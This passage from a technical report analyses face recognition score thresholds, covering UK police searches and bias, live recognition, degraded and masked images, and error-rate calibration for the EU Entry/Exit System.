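The laboratory's rates allow a rough check. If a share q of searches are for people who are in the database, then the share that return somebody is about

R = q × TPIR + (1 − q) × FPIR

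The laboratory's report does not give the thresholds the police used, so this calculation uses the widest change in its table, from 0.70 to 0.90. For R to be 56% at 0.70, q must be about 35%. At 0.90 the same searches would then return somebody 32% of the time, more than twice the 14% that the forces saw. A smaller change in the threshold would leave an even bigger gap. Real searches must therefore differ from the laboratory's in some way that made the higher threshold remove far more results.

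One possible reason is the size of the police database, which is about 92 times as large as the test one. By the formula for database size, an FPIR of 0.2% on 180,000 photographs becomes very roughly 17% on 16.5 million. If this was the main reason, much of the original 56% consisted of strangers, and the higher threshold mostly removed mistakes.

The other is picture quality. A poor CCTV image lowers the right person's score, so a threshold that rejects 8% of correct matches on sharp photographs could reject most of them in practice. In that case, the forces were right that they had missed real suspects.

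These explanations point to opposite decisions. Police can't use the share of searches returning a possible match to distinguish between them, because it counts correct and wrong candidates alike. To do that, they would need to know how often candidates were the right person before and after the change. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Liberty Investigates that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only to those who accept its biases. The published figures don't settle that question or support the forces' case for reversing the change.

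### The human check

The official defence is that people, not software, decide whom to investigate. In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government said it was confident that training and working practices protect the public from the bias, and reported that police had reissued the training. It also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the matter with help from the Forensic Science Regulator.

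This defence has some merit, because an operator who rejects a false positive from the software prevents the harm. But the National Physical Laboratory left operators out of its test, so its figures do not measure how many wrong candidates operators would fail to reject. The operators' task is also hard. The software picks out the faces most like the suspect's from among millions, and a stranger it picks is likely to resemble the suspect to a human eye too.

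The inspectorate reported in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, gives the main findings:

- In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks.
- Police did not always record their use of the technology, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.
- Forces kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

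The inspectors counted 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That share is higher than both the 14% under the stricter threshold and the earlier 56%, though the new total may include searches of other databases. Someone therefore had to judge a possible match in about 216,000 searches. If officers accepted the wrong face in one in a thousand of these, they would misidentify more than 200 people a year.

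The missing records weaken accountability, and without them nobody can work out how often the candidates at a given threshold are right. Police chiefs needed to know this in 2024, when they had to choose between two settings.

The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), whose members oversee most forces in England and Wales, had been blunter when the test came out. It accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design", and concluded that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. The inspectors' findings on records make the lack of evidence less reassuring, since unrecorded harm would leave little evidence.

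New law may follow from a consultation that the government opened in December 2025 and replied to on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) makes high-level proposals for a statutory framework and an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could, for instance, require forces to tell it before they change a threshold. In 2024, forces raised and lowered theirs without the data protection regulator hearing of the bias.

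### A new algorithm on a new scale

The Home Office had meanwhile chosen a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia for its Strategic Facial Matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) says the service "will" use the algorithm. It is unclear whether police searches have moved to it yet. According to CaraComp's summary, the inspectors still found the algorithm in use more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that police were using the Cognitec software for at least part of the period the inspectors examined.

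The laboratory tested the new algorithm on the same volunteers and essentially the same database. This time the right person came first in all 3,513 searches. The right person never scored below 3,981, and in searches for people missing from the database, nobody scored above 3,051. Any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 therefore gives a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group.

The old threshold would not work on this scale. If an administrator installed the Idemia algorithm and left the setting at 0.80, every search would return a list of candidates, because even the lowest top score for a stranger was 1,077. If the Cognitec software were set to 3,500, its searches would return nobody.

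No threshold on the new scale is equivalent to 0.80 on the old one. At 0.80, the Cognitec algorithm had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 2.7% and a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 99.0%. The Idemia algorithm has the same FPIR at a threshold between 2,120 and 2,212, but it has the same TPIR at 6,040. Matching the old false positive rate and matching the old miss rate would require settings almost 4,000 points apart. A force would do better to set the threshold at 3,500, which gives fewer errors of both kinds than the Cognitec algorithm did at 0.80.

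This is a much better algorithm, and the improvement reaches the people whom the old one served worst. At thresholds giving an overall FPIR of about 2% to 3%, the rate for Black women falls from 9.9% with Cognitec to 3.8% with Idemia. (The rate for White women rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, so the false positives that remain are more evenly spread.)

#### What a perfect score leaves open

A test that produces no errors can't show whether error rates differ between groups. By the rule of three, no false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. The 60 Black women among the volunteers would account for about 590 of those searches if everyone contributed equally, which raises the limit for them to about 0.5%. The limit is higher still if photographs of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together. The true rates for two groups could differ tenfold and the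 test would still very probably show no false positives for either.

The laboratory did find differences between groups when it moved the threshold out of the perfect range. At 2,010, which gives an overall FPIR of 5%, the FPIR was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 and over. At 7,727, which gives an overall TPIR of 95%, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people. It found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. So scores still differ between groups, and a threshold in the perfect range only keeps those differences from causing errors on these photographs.

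At 2,010 the FPIR was also 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, but with so few volunteers the differences between the six groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.068). One of the laboratory's criteria for calling a system equitable is that any differences between groups are not statistically significant. A system can meet this criterion more easily in a small test than in a large one, even though a small test provides weaker evidence that the system is equitable. The same problem affects the old algorithm's results at 0.85. It returned somebody in 1.2% of searches for Black women who were not in the database and in none of those for White people, but the laboratory could not call this gap significant.

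The perfect result also excludes comparisons between two volunteers who were identical twins, which the laboratory left out of its analysis of false positives. The twins' scores against each other were in the usual range for two photographs of one person, so a police search for one twin would also list the other at any threshold in the gap.

The threshold also depends on the size of the real database. In the National Physical Laboratory's figures for Idemia, the FPIR halves with roughly every 130 to 150 points added to the threshold: 10% at 1,860, 5% at 2,010, 2% at 2,212 and 1% at 2,343. If the FPIR grows in proportion to the database, one 92 times as large needs another 850 to 1,000 points to keep the same rate. The threshold for an FPIR of 1% would then be between 3,200 and 3,350, and a threshold of 3,500 would give false positives in a few tenths of 1% of searches. This is a crude extrapolation,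 but it suggests that 3,500 is a reasonable starting point with good photographs, though not an error-free one. With poor photographs, the lower end of the right people's scores would also drop, and the gap might close. The laboratory warns that police may have to tune the threshold to the quality of their images.

### Live recognition on the street

Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition by March 2026, according to POST. A camera scans people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a police watchlist. The watchlist has thousands of entries instead of millions, which makes false positives rarer at a given threshold. But a false positive now affects a passer-by, whom an officer may stop within seconds.

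The National Physical Laboratory carried out the best-known British test in 2022, on software from the Japanese company NEC, and published the results in 2023. It used the same volunteers for its later tests of Cognitec and Idemia. At a threshold of 0.60, about one passer-by in 6,000 would set off a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The false-alert rate grows in proportion to the watchlist, as the formula for small error rates predicts, so a force that expands its list from 1,000 names to 10,000 without changing the threshold can expect ten times as many false alerts.

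The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between groups at 0.60, but Black people set off more false alerts at lower settings. So 0.60 came to serve as a minimum as well as the setting used, and an operator under pressure to produce more alerts would have a clear reason not to go below it.

NEC's threshold of 0.60 is unrelated to 0.60 on Cognitec's scale, where even 0.70 gave false positives in a third of searches. An official comparing settings across forces could easily assume that two thresholds of 0.60 are equally strict, though nobody is likely to mistake Idemia's 3,500 for a Cognitec threshold.

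Results from street use look good. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police, using a threshold of 0.60, had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which only ten were wrong. The share of wrong alerts, about 0.5%, is harder to interpret because it depends on how many wanted people walked past as well as how often the software erred. If half as many wanted people had walked past and there had been the same ten false alerts, the share would have been almost 1% with the same software and threshold.

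Other operators have chosen a stricter 0.64. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives official figures for the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead. Over three days and ten sailings, one camera scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 and produced no alerts. Later that month, a session of less than an hour with a watchlist of 4,867 also produced none. These results provide almost no evidence about whether 0.64 is safer than 0.60. With a watchlist of 1,942, the laboratory's rates at 0.60 imply one false alert in about 31,000 faces, so even at that looser threshold the expected number among 2,038 faces is only 0.07.

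A test also covers only one version of one system. POST lists NEC, Cognitec and Idemia among the companies whose software British forces use, and a good result for one supplier's 2022 release is no evidence about another supplier's software or about the same supplier's next release. APCC likewise noted that the bias found in the Police National Database's algorithm was not a finding about other systems. Each force therefore has to check its own system, as Essex Police did. It paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). ICO was still working with the force on those problems in March 2026.

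## Thresholds set on clear photographs and applied to poor ones

The National Physical Laboratory tested police software on photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Faces in CCTV footage can be far smaller. According to Luevano (2026), watchlist operators and forensic examiners may have to compare a clear mugshot or identity document with a surveillance image 16 to 32 pixels across.

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (July 2026), Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues measured how a threshold chosen on clear photographs performs on poor ones. Their experiment concerns whether the person being searched for is in the database at all, a question that every database search raises.

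### An experiment with blurred and shrunken faces

The researchers used mugshots of 12,926 Black men from the MORPH dataset. For 2,123 of the men, they used the newest photograph as the search image and older ones as database entries. They ran searches both with and without the right man in the database. They repeated this on nine databases, which held between 2,500 and 12,926 men and one to four photographs of each.

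The database photographs stayed clear, but each search image came in four versions. One was the original, and one had a moderate blur, like that from a badly focused camera. For the other two, the researchers shrank the face to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels and then enlarged it, which left only as much detail as a face with about six or five pixels between the eyes, respectively.

Ten matchers, or recognition models, searched for each face. All ten were AdaFace models, a type of neural network suited to poor images. They had the same design and training photographs and differed only in their random starting values for training.

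The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether the man was in the database. The first used a fixed threshold of 0.495, which made the two kinds of error equally common on original images and a database with two photographs of each man. The researchers kept this threshold for every other combination of database and image quality. The second method retuned the threshold for each combination, using the correct answers. No real operator would have those answers, but this method shows the best that any threshold could achieve at equal error rates. The third used no threshold and declared the man present only if all ten matchers ranked the same person first.

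These are the shares of correct decisions for the database with two photographs of each of the 12,926 men:

| Search image | Man present: fixed threshold | Man present: retuned | Man present: agreement | Man absent: fixed threshold | Man absent: retuned | Man absent: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 93.9% |
| Blurred | 33.0% | 91.1% | 86.3% | 100% | 91.0% | 97.3% |
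| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | 89.5% | 84.2% | 100% | 89.2% | 96.7% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | 64.4% | 33.0% | 100% | 65.1% | 98.4% |

With a fixed threshold, the system recognised only 0.6% to 1.7% of the men who were in the nine databases on the worst images. Accuracy, the average of the shares it got right for men in the database and men not in it, fell by up to 49.4 percentage points, from 99.8% to 50.4%. Answering "not in the database" to every search would score 50%.

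Having more photographs of each man raised the share recognised, because only one photograph had to score above the threshold. At 18 by 18 pixels, the share rose from 22.8% with one photograph per man to 43.7% with four.

An operator who monitored only false positives would have noticed nothing wrong, because the FPIR fell from 0.2% on the original images to practically zero on the degraded ones.

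### Why the few accepted matches were correct

Whenever the fixed threshold accepted a man who was in the database, the top-ranked face was his. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a poor search image lowers the right man's score towards the strangers' scores, and the threshold of 0.495 is far above both. At the worst quality, only about 19 of the 2,123 images for each matcher are recognisable enough to reach it, and strangers' scores hardly ever come close.

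Lowering the threshold increases false matches. At the worst image quality, the retuned threshold for the database in the table was 0.322, and 35% of searches for men who were not in it returned a match. Even when the man was in the database and the software returned a match, it ranked the wrong person first in 16% to 34% of cases, depending on the database.

Agreement between matchers works better because it depends on the order of the scores instead of their level. If blur lowers every score by a similar amount, the right man can still come first. When a man isn't in the database, the ten matchers also tend to pick different lookalikes. With clear images and one photograph per man in the database, they named an average of 4.3 different people for an absent man, but almost always just one for a man who was present. At the worst quality the averages were 5.4 and 3.6, so agreement was rarer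 for men who were present but still a good sign. When all ten matchers agreed and the man was in the database, they had the right man at least 97% of the time.

At the worst image quality, agreement and the retuned threshold have almost the same accuracy, at 65.7% and 64.8%. But this measure gives equal weight to men who are in the database and men who aren't, and an investigator may search mostly for people who aren't. If only 100 of 1,000 searches were for men in the database, the retuned threshold would produce about 380 leads, based on the figures above, and 42 to 54 of them would name the right man. Agreement would produce about 47 leads, of which about 32 would be right. The fixed threshold would produce one lead.

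The agreement rule also has weaknesses. With clear images, all ten matchers returned the same stranger in 6.1% of searches for absent men, about 30 times the FPIR of the fixed threshold. Someone also has to choose the number of matchers. At the worst quality, with one photograph per man, the rule found 52% of the men who were present and wrongly accepted 25% of those who were absent when it used two matchers. With ten matchers, it found 28% and wrongly accepted 2%.

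It is also unclear how well agreement between matchers would work for the police. The largest database in the experiment held about 52,000 photographs. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million, which would give ten similar matchers many more chances to agree on the same close lookalike. The experiment also covered only one demographic group. It degraded each image in only one way, but real footage may combine blur, bad lighting and a turned head.

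An operator with a single matcher could instead use the ranks of the top-ranked person's other photographs, as *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) does. With mugshot-quality images, when another photograph of that person came second, about 85% of the searches were for somebody in the database. This method needs at least two photographs of each person.

### Thresholds inherited from earlier papers

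The way software prepares a photograph can also make a threshold too low. Face recognition systems normally find the eyes, nose and mouth, move them to standard positions and crop away most of the background. Skipping these steps changes the scores.

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, checked four thresholds that researchers had been copying from paper to paper since 2021. Each was supposed to give an FMR of 1% on a particular network. The team compared every pair among 500 photographs, once as aligned crops and once as whole images:

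| Network | Inherited threshold | FMR, aligned crops | FMR, whole images | Threshold for 1%, aligned crops | Threshold for 1%, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 1.41% | 2.32% | 0.179 | 0.202 |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 1.82% | 3.67% | 0.271 | 0.311 |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.467 | 0.483 |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.79% | 5.36% | 0.288 | 0.402 |

On whole images, the thresholds let through 2.3 to 5.4 times as many false matches as intended. Three of the four thresholds were already too low for aligned crops, so the use of whole images explains only part of the excess. Switching from crops to whole images multiplied the false match rate by nearly seven on MobileFace but by less than 1.2 on FaceNet.

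The 500 photographs had no identity labels, so a few pairs could have shown the same person. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a second dataset with one photograph of each labelled person. The FMR was 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole images.

They attribute the higher scores to shared background and framing. A network that receives the whole picture gives two strangers a higher similarity score if they were photographed in similar surroundings, even if their faces look different.

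Blur and background therefore require opposite corrections. Blur in the search image mainly lowers mated scores, so the system fails to recognise people unless the operator lowers the threshold. Shared background raises non-mated scores, and the operator has to raise the threshold to stop strangers from matching. An operator who knows only that the images have changed can't tell which way to move it. At a gate, the operator would hear about missed matches from travellers who were turned away, but impostors who got through would have no reason to report the false matches.

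The effect of background is also easier to remove, because the software can crop the photograph but cannot recover detail the camera never captured.

If a threshold suppresses the wrong results, blur leads only to missed matches. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) studied searches that return the top-ranked face whatever its score. Beyond a certain level of blur or loss of resolution, the share of searches that returned the wrong person rose sharply. This can happen even if strangers' scores don't rise, because the right person's score only has to fall below the highest of theirs.

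### Face masks in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic changed, within weeks, the images that face recognition cameras captured. NIST's tests from 2020 are too old to describe current software, but they show how a sudden change in images affected many algorithms when thresholds stayed the same.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms. They set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of one in 100,000 on unmasked faces. Then they digitally drew masks on photographs taken at US border crossings and compared the masked photographs with unmasked portraits from immigration applications.

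With masks that reached nearly to the eyes, the FNMR of the most accurate algorithms rose from about 0.3% to about 5%. Other algorithms that had missed fewer than 1% of unmasked travellers missed between 20% and 50% of masked ones. The FMR usually fell slightly, so masks made the systems less convenient without making them less secure. Some misses occurred because the software found no face or rejected the image, which NIST counts as a non-match. A second attempt in the same mask may not help a traveller who fails for such a reason.

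By November 2020, developers had submitted 65 newer algorithms, which Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added to the test. The median FNMR with masks was about 25% lower than for the earlier algorithms, but some developers improved far more. These figures are for a wide, light-blue mask covering about half the nose:

| Developer | Older algorithm: FNMR without mask | Older algorithm: FNMR with mask | Newer algorithm: FNMR without mask | Newer algorithm: FNMR with mask |
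|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.1% | 64.7% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| AiMall | 1.3% | 39.2% | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Dahua | 0.4% | 17.8% | 0.3% | 6.6% |

NIST set a new threshold for each version, so the gains come from better software, not a more lenient setting. But new software was not essential, since a November 2019 algorithm from the developer Deepglint had the fewest misses for this mask, at 2.4%.

The second report also tested pairs in which both people wore masks, as might happen if an airport photographed passengers at check-in and again at the gate. At the same threshold, most algorithms had an FMR 10 to 100 times higher. A threshold meant to let through one impostor in 100,000 would have let through between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Many algorithms also rejected fewer genuine passengers than when only one image had a mask, so an airport that counted only rejections would have seen an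 improvement. Idemia's newer algorithm and one from the company Pensees kept the FMR roughly constant for every combination of masked and unmasked images.

These results suggest that a flaw in one image lowers a pair's similarity score, while a flaw shared by both images raises it. This would explain the results for blurred search images, shared backgrounds and masks. It may also explain why strangers' faces in tiny images scored high against each other in Grother's example.

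### Rejecting images or adjusting the threshold

An operator can refuse to compare poor images. This causes little trouble at a gate, where the traveller can face the camera again, or in video with many frames of the same person. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) describes a filter for CCTV that discards poor images before the software compares the rest with clear portraits at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

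If there is only one image of a person, rejecting it means that person cannot be matched. Suppose a system has an FNMR of 10%, and a filter that removes 15% of the images lowers the FNMR on the rest to 3%. The system now recognises 82% of people instead of 90%, even though its reported FNMR has fallen. NIST prevents this apparent improvement by counting refused images as non-matches.

The database can also contain poor images. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a Scottish review found a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition. Removing them would leave fewer people for a search to find. Only 2% of Police Scotland's 4,006 searches in 2023–24 returned a potential match. Biometric Update attributes this to image quality, but another possible reason is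 that few of the people searched for were in the database.

The alternative is a threshold that depends on image quality. In the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues, the best threshold ranged across databases from 0.455 to 0.519 for original images and from 0.296 to 0.333 for the worst ones, so image quality affected it much more than the choice of database did. For the database in the table, lowering the threshold from 0.495 to 0.373 for images of 18 by 18 pixels raised the share of men recognised from 33% to 89.5%, but it also raised the FPIR from almost zero to about 11%. A detective with time to check each lead might accept that rate, but it would be too high for an automatic gate.

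Lowering the threshold for poor images at a gate would also give impostors a reason to present a blurred image, since the software would accept a weaker match. The operator would need a reliable measure of image quality before each comparison, but existing measures only partly predict which images will fail.

Masks are easier to handle because software can often detect them. Ngan and colleagues suggest adding a mask detector and storing two templates for each unmasked face, one of the whole face and one of the area around the eyes. The system would compare whole faces when neither image has a mask and the eye areas otherwise. The operator would still have to calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of comparison, using test pairs of that kind.

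## European border checks: setting a threshold from a legal error rate

To calibrate a threshold well, a border force needs test pairs that are representative of its travellers, but privacy law often stops it from collecting them. The European Union faces this problem with its new border system. The law sets the error rates, and others must find the thresholds that meet them.

### Two face checks with separate thresholds

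The Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU with a digital record that includes a facial image and fingerprints. It started on 12 October 2025 and reached full deployment on 10 April 2026, according to the *EES Quarterly Report* (2026) from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the central system. By then it had registered more than 52 million entries and exits, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*.

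Not every country carries out all the biometric checks, though. A formal 150-day grace period ended on 6 September 2026 (Corry, *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time to implement the Entry-Exit*, 2026). Officials then informally let nine countries delay full checks indefinitely, according to Liang's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (2026) names France, Germany and Italy among them and mentions technical problems and fears of delays. In early December the travel industry still considered waiting times "unacceptable" (Cudahy, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*, 2026).

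Before enrolling a visitor, the border force compares their live face with the passport photograph, using its own software and threshold. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, explains that this check exists to stop people from enrolling with forged documents. On later visits, a central matching service run by eu-LISA compares a new image with the stored one.

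A mistake in the local check can undermine the central one. If an impostor passes the local check with someone else's passport, the system stores the impostor's face under the passport holder's name. On the impostor's next visit, the central service will compare his face with the stored picture of him and correctly report a match.

### What the law fixes

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets the limits for the central service. At an FMR of 0.05%, the FNMR must be below 1% for faces and below 0.5% for fingerprints. The score threshold that meets these limits depends on the algorithm, and can be 0.5 for one and 3,500 for another.

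According to Apila, no such rule sets out how member states should calibrate the local check. In 2015, the EU border agency Frontex published guidelines for automated border gates that recommended an FNMR below 5% at an FMR of 0.1%. Under that guidance, a gate could reject up to 50,000 of a million genuine travellers, compared with 10,000 under the limit for the central service. The gate would accept 1,000 of a million impostors with randomly chosen passports, and the central service would accept 500.

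Apila considers the 2015 figures out of date, and the newer figures are not strict either. In NIST's 2020 mask tests, the best algorithms rejected only about 0.3% of unmasked travellers at an FMR of one in 100,000, fifty times stricter than the EU's limit. A good algorithm can therefore meet the legal limit over a wide range of thresholds.

The Decision also requires eu-LISA to measure the error rates at least monthly, on real data from each member state. To measure the FMR, the system compares a traveller's new sample with the stored samples of randomly chosen other people, so any match is false. To measure the FNMR, it counts the genuine travellers who failed to match their own record and whose identity was confirmed by other means. The Decision calls these mated comparisons "assumed" because an impostor could be among them.

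This procedure would detect many of the changes described in earlier sections. If a software update moved the scores to a new scale, or new cameras produced darker pictures, the measured rates would change and eu-LISA could adjust the threshold. But the procedure covers only the central service, and member states have to find their own data for the local check.

### Calibrating on people who do not exist

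Synthetic faces seem to avoid the privacy problem, since a border force can generate any number of them without anyone's consent. Apila tested whether thresholds set using synthetic faces work on real ones.

The study used two synthetic datasets. FLUXSyn-ID has 14,889 invented people, each with a document-style portrait and "live" pictures like those from a border camera. Syn-Multi-PIE has 10,000 invented people, with controlled changes in lighting and pose. Apila used EdgeFace-S, a small recognition network that could run on border equipment, to compare the images, and sampled 100 million non-mated pairs from each dataset. The thresholds were quantiles of the non-mated scores.

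For that target, FLUXSyn-ID gave a threshold of 0.492, Syn-Multi-PIE gave 0.640, and the two datasets combined gave 0.567. Even the strictest FLUXSyn-ID threshold, 0.630 for a target of one false match in 100,000 (0.001%), is below the loosest Syn-Multi-PIE threshold, which is for a target of one in 1,000. A border force that used FLUXSyn-ID and the stricter target would therefore have a more lenient gate than one that used Syn-Multi-PIE and the looser target.

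Thresholds based on synthetic faces are too strict for real ones, probably because the network gives pairs of different synthetic people higher similarity scores than pairs of different real people. The average score for such pairs was 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE and 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID, compared with only 0.015 in both of the real datasets that Apila used.

Thresholds set on one dataset can produce large errors on the other. With FLUXSyn-ID's threshold for an FMR of 0.1%, the FMR on Syn-Multi-PIE was 2.39%, or 24 times the target. With the threshold for 0.001%, the FMR was 0.132%, or 132 times the target. As in the invented example at the start, the FMR exceeded its target by a larger factor at the stricter setting. In the other direction, Syn-Multi-PIE's strictest threshold rejected 14% of the mated pairs in FLUXSyn-ID.

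### Results on real photographs

The first real dataset, Color FERET, contains frontal portraits of 994 people taken under controlled conditions, much like passport photographs. The second, CFPW, contains 20 frontal photographs of each of 500 people, with large differences in expression and lighting. These are the shares of mated pairs that the thresholds rejected:

| Target FMR | Portraits, FLUXSyn-ID threshold | Portraits, Syn-Multi-PIE threshold | Portraits, combined threshold | Varied photographs, Syn-Multi-PIE threshold | Varied photographs, combined threshold |
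|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000% | 0.329% | 0.000% | 28.47% | 14.21% |
| 0.05% | 0.000% | 0.657% | 0.082% | 34.52% | 19.05% |
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 1.972% | 0.548% | 48.78% | 32.77% |
| 0.005% | 0.055% | 2.957% | 0.904% | 55.15% | 38.89% |
| 0.001% | 0.219% | 5.942% | 2.574% | 67.62% | 53.01% |

On portraits, FLUXSyn-ID's threshold for a target of 0.1% gave an observed FMR of 0.0007%, or about 26 false matches in 3.7 million comparisons, compared with the 3,700 the target allowed. The threshold was far stricter than intended, but the mated scores were high enough that it rejected no mated pairs. At the strictest setting, FLUXSyn-ID's threshold rejected eight of the 3,652 mated pairs and Syn-Multi-PIE's rejected 217.

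At the legal FMR of 0.05%, all three calibrations kept the FNMR on portraits below 1%. A border force that tested only on portraits could therefore conclude that any of the three was acceptable.

Results on the varied photographs were very different. At the same setting, the combined calibration rejected 19% of mated pairs and Syn-Multi-PIE's rejected 35%. FLUXSyn-ID's thresholds did better, but their FNMR also rose quickly as the target became stricter. The strictest threshold, 0.630, lies between two others that Apila tried on these photographs, 0.597 and 0.640, so its FNMR must have been between 19% and 28%. The false match rates were again far below their targets, at most 0.0005%, so a lower threshold would have accepted more genuine pairs and still met the target.

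Apila expects real border conditions to lie somewhere between these two datasets, because the cameras and poses are partly standardised, but the study doesn't show where. It also used only one small network. A larger one might separate mated from non-mated pairs well enough that a badly placed threshold would cause few errors.

A threshold that is too strict for ordinary travellers can still be useful against fraud because it lets through fewer morphs. A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces so that both can use the same passport.

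### How many comparisons a low error rate needs

Real photographs solve the problem of unrepresentative faces but bring a shortage of data. The rule of three gives the size of test needed. Its bound of 3/n, at 95% confidence, is the error rate p at which n independent trials have only a 5% chance of producing no errors:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This gives the smallest test that can establish a given rate:

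| FMR to establish | Comparisons needed, with no false match | People needed if each appears in only one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 600,000 |

Testing 300 mated pairs without an error is enough to establish an FNMR below 1%, so the other part of the legal requirement, the false match rate, is much harder to check.

Even these numbers are too small in practice, because a good system can fail such a test. If a system's true FMR is 0.025%, half the legal figure, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false matches in 6,000 comparisons. With 60,000 comparisons, the tester could allow up to 20 false matches and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%. The same system would then pass about 92% of the time.

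Testers usually get more comparisons by using each photograph many times, which is how 994 people yield 3.7 million non-mated pairs in Color FERET. These pairs are not independent. A man whose face resembles many others will produce many false matches, and another sample of 994 people might not include anyone like him. If each person could appear in only one pair, the dataset would provide 497 comparisons, and a test without errors would show only that the FMR is below about 0.6%. The 3.7 million pairs provide as much information as some number of independent comparisons between 497 and 3.7 million.

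Setting a threshold for a very low FMR is difficult for the same reason. With 3.7 million scores, a target of 0.001% puts the threshold at about the 37th highest score. The other scores have little effect, and a few pairs of siblings, or one person recorded under two names, can move the threshold. Apila's results for portraits may show this problem. From the FLUXSyn-ID threshold for 0.1% to the one for 0.005%, the target falls by a factor of 20, but the observed FMR falls only from 0.0007% to 0.0003%. Some of the roughly eleven pairs that still matched may have been relatives or the same person recorded under two names.

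With 100 million synthetic pairs, by contrast, the same target puts the threshold at the 1,000th highest score, so it varies much less from one sample to the next. But it is estimated from the wrong population, so generating another billion pairs wouldn't bring it closer to the right value for real travellers.

### An error rate of which comparisons?

A legal error rate stays meaningful after software changes that would make a legal score meaningless. If the Decision had required a score of at least 0.80, a new supplier's algorithm could have complied while letting in nearly everybody or nearly nobody, as the British move from Cognitec to Idemia illustrates. Because the Decision sets an error rate instead, eu-LISA can change the software and measure which new threshold meets it. The rule also limits both kinds of error, so an operator can't comply simply by turning more travellers away.

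An error rate has a definite meaning only for a stated set of comparisons. Two border forces could both correctly report a false match rate of 0.1% while using different thresholds, 0.492 and 0.640, because each measured the rate on its own test data. eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief from March 2026 written with the Commission, Europol and Frontex, warns of this kind of fragmentation if every country chooses its own datasets and metrics.

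The central service has a clearer definition, but its random pairs are easier to tell apart than an impostor and the holder of a carefully chosen passport. If men and women are equally common, half of all random pairs are a man and a woman, and such pairs hardly ever match. An overall FMR of 0.05% then means about 0.1% for two people of the same sex, and more for people who are also alike in age and ancestry. The measurements also exclude any travellers whom border guards let through without biometric checks when queues are long.

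Long queues also give a border force a reason to lower its local threshold, because every traveller whom the software rejects takes up an officer's time. Without good non-mated test pairs, the force cannot tell how many more impostors a lower threshold would admit.

Better test data would help most here, and the obvious source is the Entry/Exit System, which holds millions of real faces. eu-LISA still strongly recommends real operational data over synthetic data for measuring accuracy. The law clearly allows the agency to use such data to test the central matching service, but probably not other software that member states buy. The brief therefore proposes a common collection of real biometric data for testing and, later, a central platform for running the tests. Border forces could then calibrate their local checks on the same faces, though each would still have to find out how much its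 travellers and cameras differ from those in the collection.

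## Ageing faces, irises and fingerprints under an unchanged threshold

A border gate may compare a traveller with the same passport photograph for ten years. In template ageing, the stored sample stays the same while the person changes, so mated scores drop and more of them fall below the threshold. In the earlier invented example, a drop of 0.05 in the average mated score raises the FNMR at a threshold of 0.309 from 0.18% to 0.80%.

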